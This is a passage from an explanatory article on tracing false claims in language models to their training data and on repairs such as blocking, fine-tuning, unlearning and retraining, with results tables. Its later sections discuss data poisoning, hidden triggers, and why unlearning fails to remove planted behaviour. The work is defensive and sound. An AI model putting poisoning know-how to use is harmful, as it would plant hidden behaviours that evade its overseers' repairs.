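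Yu and colleagues found that the evidence in a document often lies in a few tokens, so averaging over the whole text hides it. The standard error measure makes this worse by multiplying each token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to that token. A token predicted with 99% confidence keeps only 1% of its weight, even if it is the year or name that matters. Removing this factor and counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. These results come mostly from invented facts in fine-tuning data, and the method may help less with pretraining text, which is messier.

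Word search is the better starting point for a specific false claim because it takes little computation and is easy to check. Influence estimates are worth the extra computation when nobody knows what words to look for, but people still have to read the highest-scoring documents.

### Retraining without the suspected text

The strongest test is to train the model again without the suspected documents and see whether the fault disappears. This is practical for most fine-tuning sets. For pretraining, it is usually practical only with a smaller model, or by restarting from a version saved before the documents came up in training. Results from a smaller model are limited because it may never have learned the error.

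A model can still reproduce a claim after developers remove the sentences that state it from the training data. In the Wikipedia experiment by Sindlinger and colleagues, the model trained on the full text had learned roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts that had enough support in the text. The researchers then removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both halves of a learned fact, along with many that mentioned only one. The retrained model failed on only 261 of those facts. It may have inferred the others from related text or guessed a likely answer, and the filter may have missed some variants of names. Chance also affected the result, because the team trained each model only once.

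If a model retrained without the suspect pages still gives the wrong year, those pages may have been only one of several causes. If the wrong year disappears, the developer should repeat the training runs with and without the pages, using different random starting values, before concluding that the pages caused the error.

### When the training data are secret

Outsiders can't search the training data or calculate its influence for most commercial models, but they can narrow down the possible sources of a fault. They can give the model the opening words of a suspected source and see how it continues, as the researchers who traced "vegetative electron microscopy" did. They can also search public collections that the developer probably used, such as Common Crawl, and count how many pages support each version of a claim.

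Dates can also help trace a false claim to its source. If the claim first appeared on a web page in March 2025, a model whose training data ended in 2024 can't have learned it from that page. If several models with later data repeat the claim without retrieval and several older ones don't, the page or its copies are a likely source. This comparison isn't proof, because newer models differ in other ways too. The public summaries of training data that EU law requires can show whether a large website was among the sources.

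An outsider can send the developer the exact prompts, the number of runs and the share of faulty answers. With these details, the developer can repeat the test and check its own files, which it couldn't do with a single screenshot.

### Comparing the repairs

The right repair depends on where the fault is and how quickly it could hurt someone.

| Repair | Time until it works | Main cost | Side effects | How the fault can return |
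|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the source page | Until the tool next fetches it; no effect on trained models | Persuading the site's owner | Few | From copies of the old page |
| Block a phrase | Minutes or hours | A check on every answer | Also blocks explanations of the error | In different words |
| Fine-tune on corrections | Hours or days | Writing and checking examples | Can damage unrelated abilities | In indirect questions |
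| Unlearn the bad text | Hours for small models | Finding bad text, and good text to protect | Changes some unrelated answers | After later fine-tuning |
| Clean and retrain | Weeks or months for a large model | A full training run | Changes many other answers | From bad items that remain |

When an error comes from a live web page, the natural first step is to correct the page, although some search tools go on citing stored copies for days. The correction also stops the next crawl from collecting the mistake again, so it is worth making even when the fault is in the model.

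Blocking is the fastest way to deal with a dangerous learned error. A more careful version replaces the bad phrase. Programming assistants, for example, often suggest outdated functions because their training data contain so much old code. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that detects an outdated function, discards everything from that point on, inserts the new function and has the model continue. The tool corrects only the errors on its list, slows each answer it corrects and leaves the model unchanged.

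The same researchers compared ways of changing the model. They collected prompts to which three small code models sometimes responded with an outdated function, then applied eight unlearning methods and one that trained the models towards the official replacement. These are some of the results for Qwen2.5-Coder, which has 3 billion parameters:

| Treatment | Answers with the outdated function | Answers with the replacement | Score on a general coding test |
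|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 19.6% | 51.8% |
| Training towards the replacement | 0.8% | 88.0% | 4.3% |
| Random-label training | 0.03% | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 13.1% | 27.4% | 53.1% |
| Gradient difference | 5.4% | 35.3% | 51.2% |

Training towards the replacement removed nearly all the model's ability to write working programs, as the last column shows, although it looks like the best repair in the other columns. Random-label training, which teaches the model arbitrary answers to the problem prompts, was just as destructive. Negative preference optimisation lowers the probability of bad answers more gently, but it left more than a third of the fault in place. Gradient difference did best overall. It runs training in reverse on the bad examples while training normally on good ones, which helps the model keep its abilities. It took about 8 hours on average,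 and all the methods ran on a single graphics card.

Gradient difference still had side effects. On unrelated prompts, the treated Qwen2.5-Coder models used the same function as before in 95% of cases, but the DeepSeek-Coder models did so in only 76%. Functions that became outdated after a model's training data ended were also much harder to remove, probably because they appeared as correct throughout the training text. A factual error repeated in every source might be hard to unlearn for the same reason.

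Fine-tuning on corrections can do less harm than it did for code. A short round of fine-tuning on correct medical answers repaired most of the broad misbehaviour in Epifano's experiment. But corrections can fix a direct answer without fixing other answers that depend on it, as with the false capital cities, so the tests should include indirect questions.

### Whether unlearning lasts

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers use the word "unlearning" too loosely. By their definition, unlearning part of the training data should produce a model nearly indistinguishable from one trained on the rest. Many tests check only whether the model stops giving a certain answer. A chatbot that refused every question about the bridge would pass such a test because it no longer gave the wrong year, but a model retrained without the five bad pages would probably give the right one.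 By this standard, the code experiments measured suppression, since nobody compared the treated models with retrained ones.

The difference matters because suppressed information can come back. Yoon, Jun and No cite studies in which researchers recovered it by paraphrasing or translating questions, or by storing the model's parameters with less precision, a routine way to save memory. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) also reviews evidence that many methods mainly suppress outputs, and that later training on related data can restore information that seemed to be gone.

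Harmless later training can do the same. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, made a model forget the full names of invented authors. Fine-tuning it on questions that asked for other authors' names in the same form brought the forgotten names back, while questions about the forgotten authors' birthplaces and jobs had much less effect. Similar sentence structure seems to reactivate the old answer more than a shared subject does. Rewording the text in many ways before unlearning it made the names less likely to return. A developer should therefore repeat the original tests after every later round of fine-tuning, even on an unrelated subject.

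Deliberate poisoning is harder to undo. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods. Even when given every poisoned item, none of the methods removed the effects of all the types of attack tested. *MUBox* (2025) reports similarly uneven results for image classifiers. Two of the methods it tested kept the classifier accurate but left almost all of the poison's effect.

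A developer seldom finds every poisoned item. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) notes that existing methods get rapidly worse when developers have identified less than 80% of the bad data. If 250 documents were planted, a developer would need to find at least 200 to avoid this decline.

Retraining has the same weakness. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out that any poison left in the data will produce the hidden behaviour again in the new model. Their method tries to remove a trigger when only some of the poison is known, and its average loss of accuracy was 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for an earlier method. Cleaning and retraining is still the most thorough repair for accidental errors that a search can find. Because it takes a long time, a developer will usually block the dangerous answer first, then correct the model by fine-tuning, and remove the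 bad documents before training the next model.
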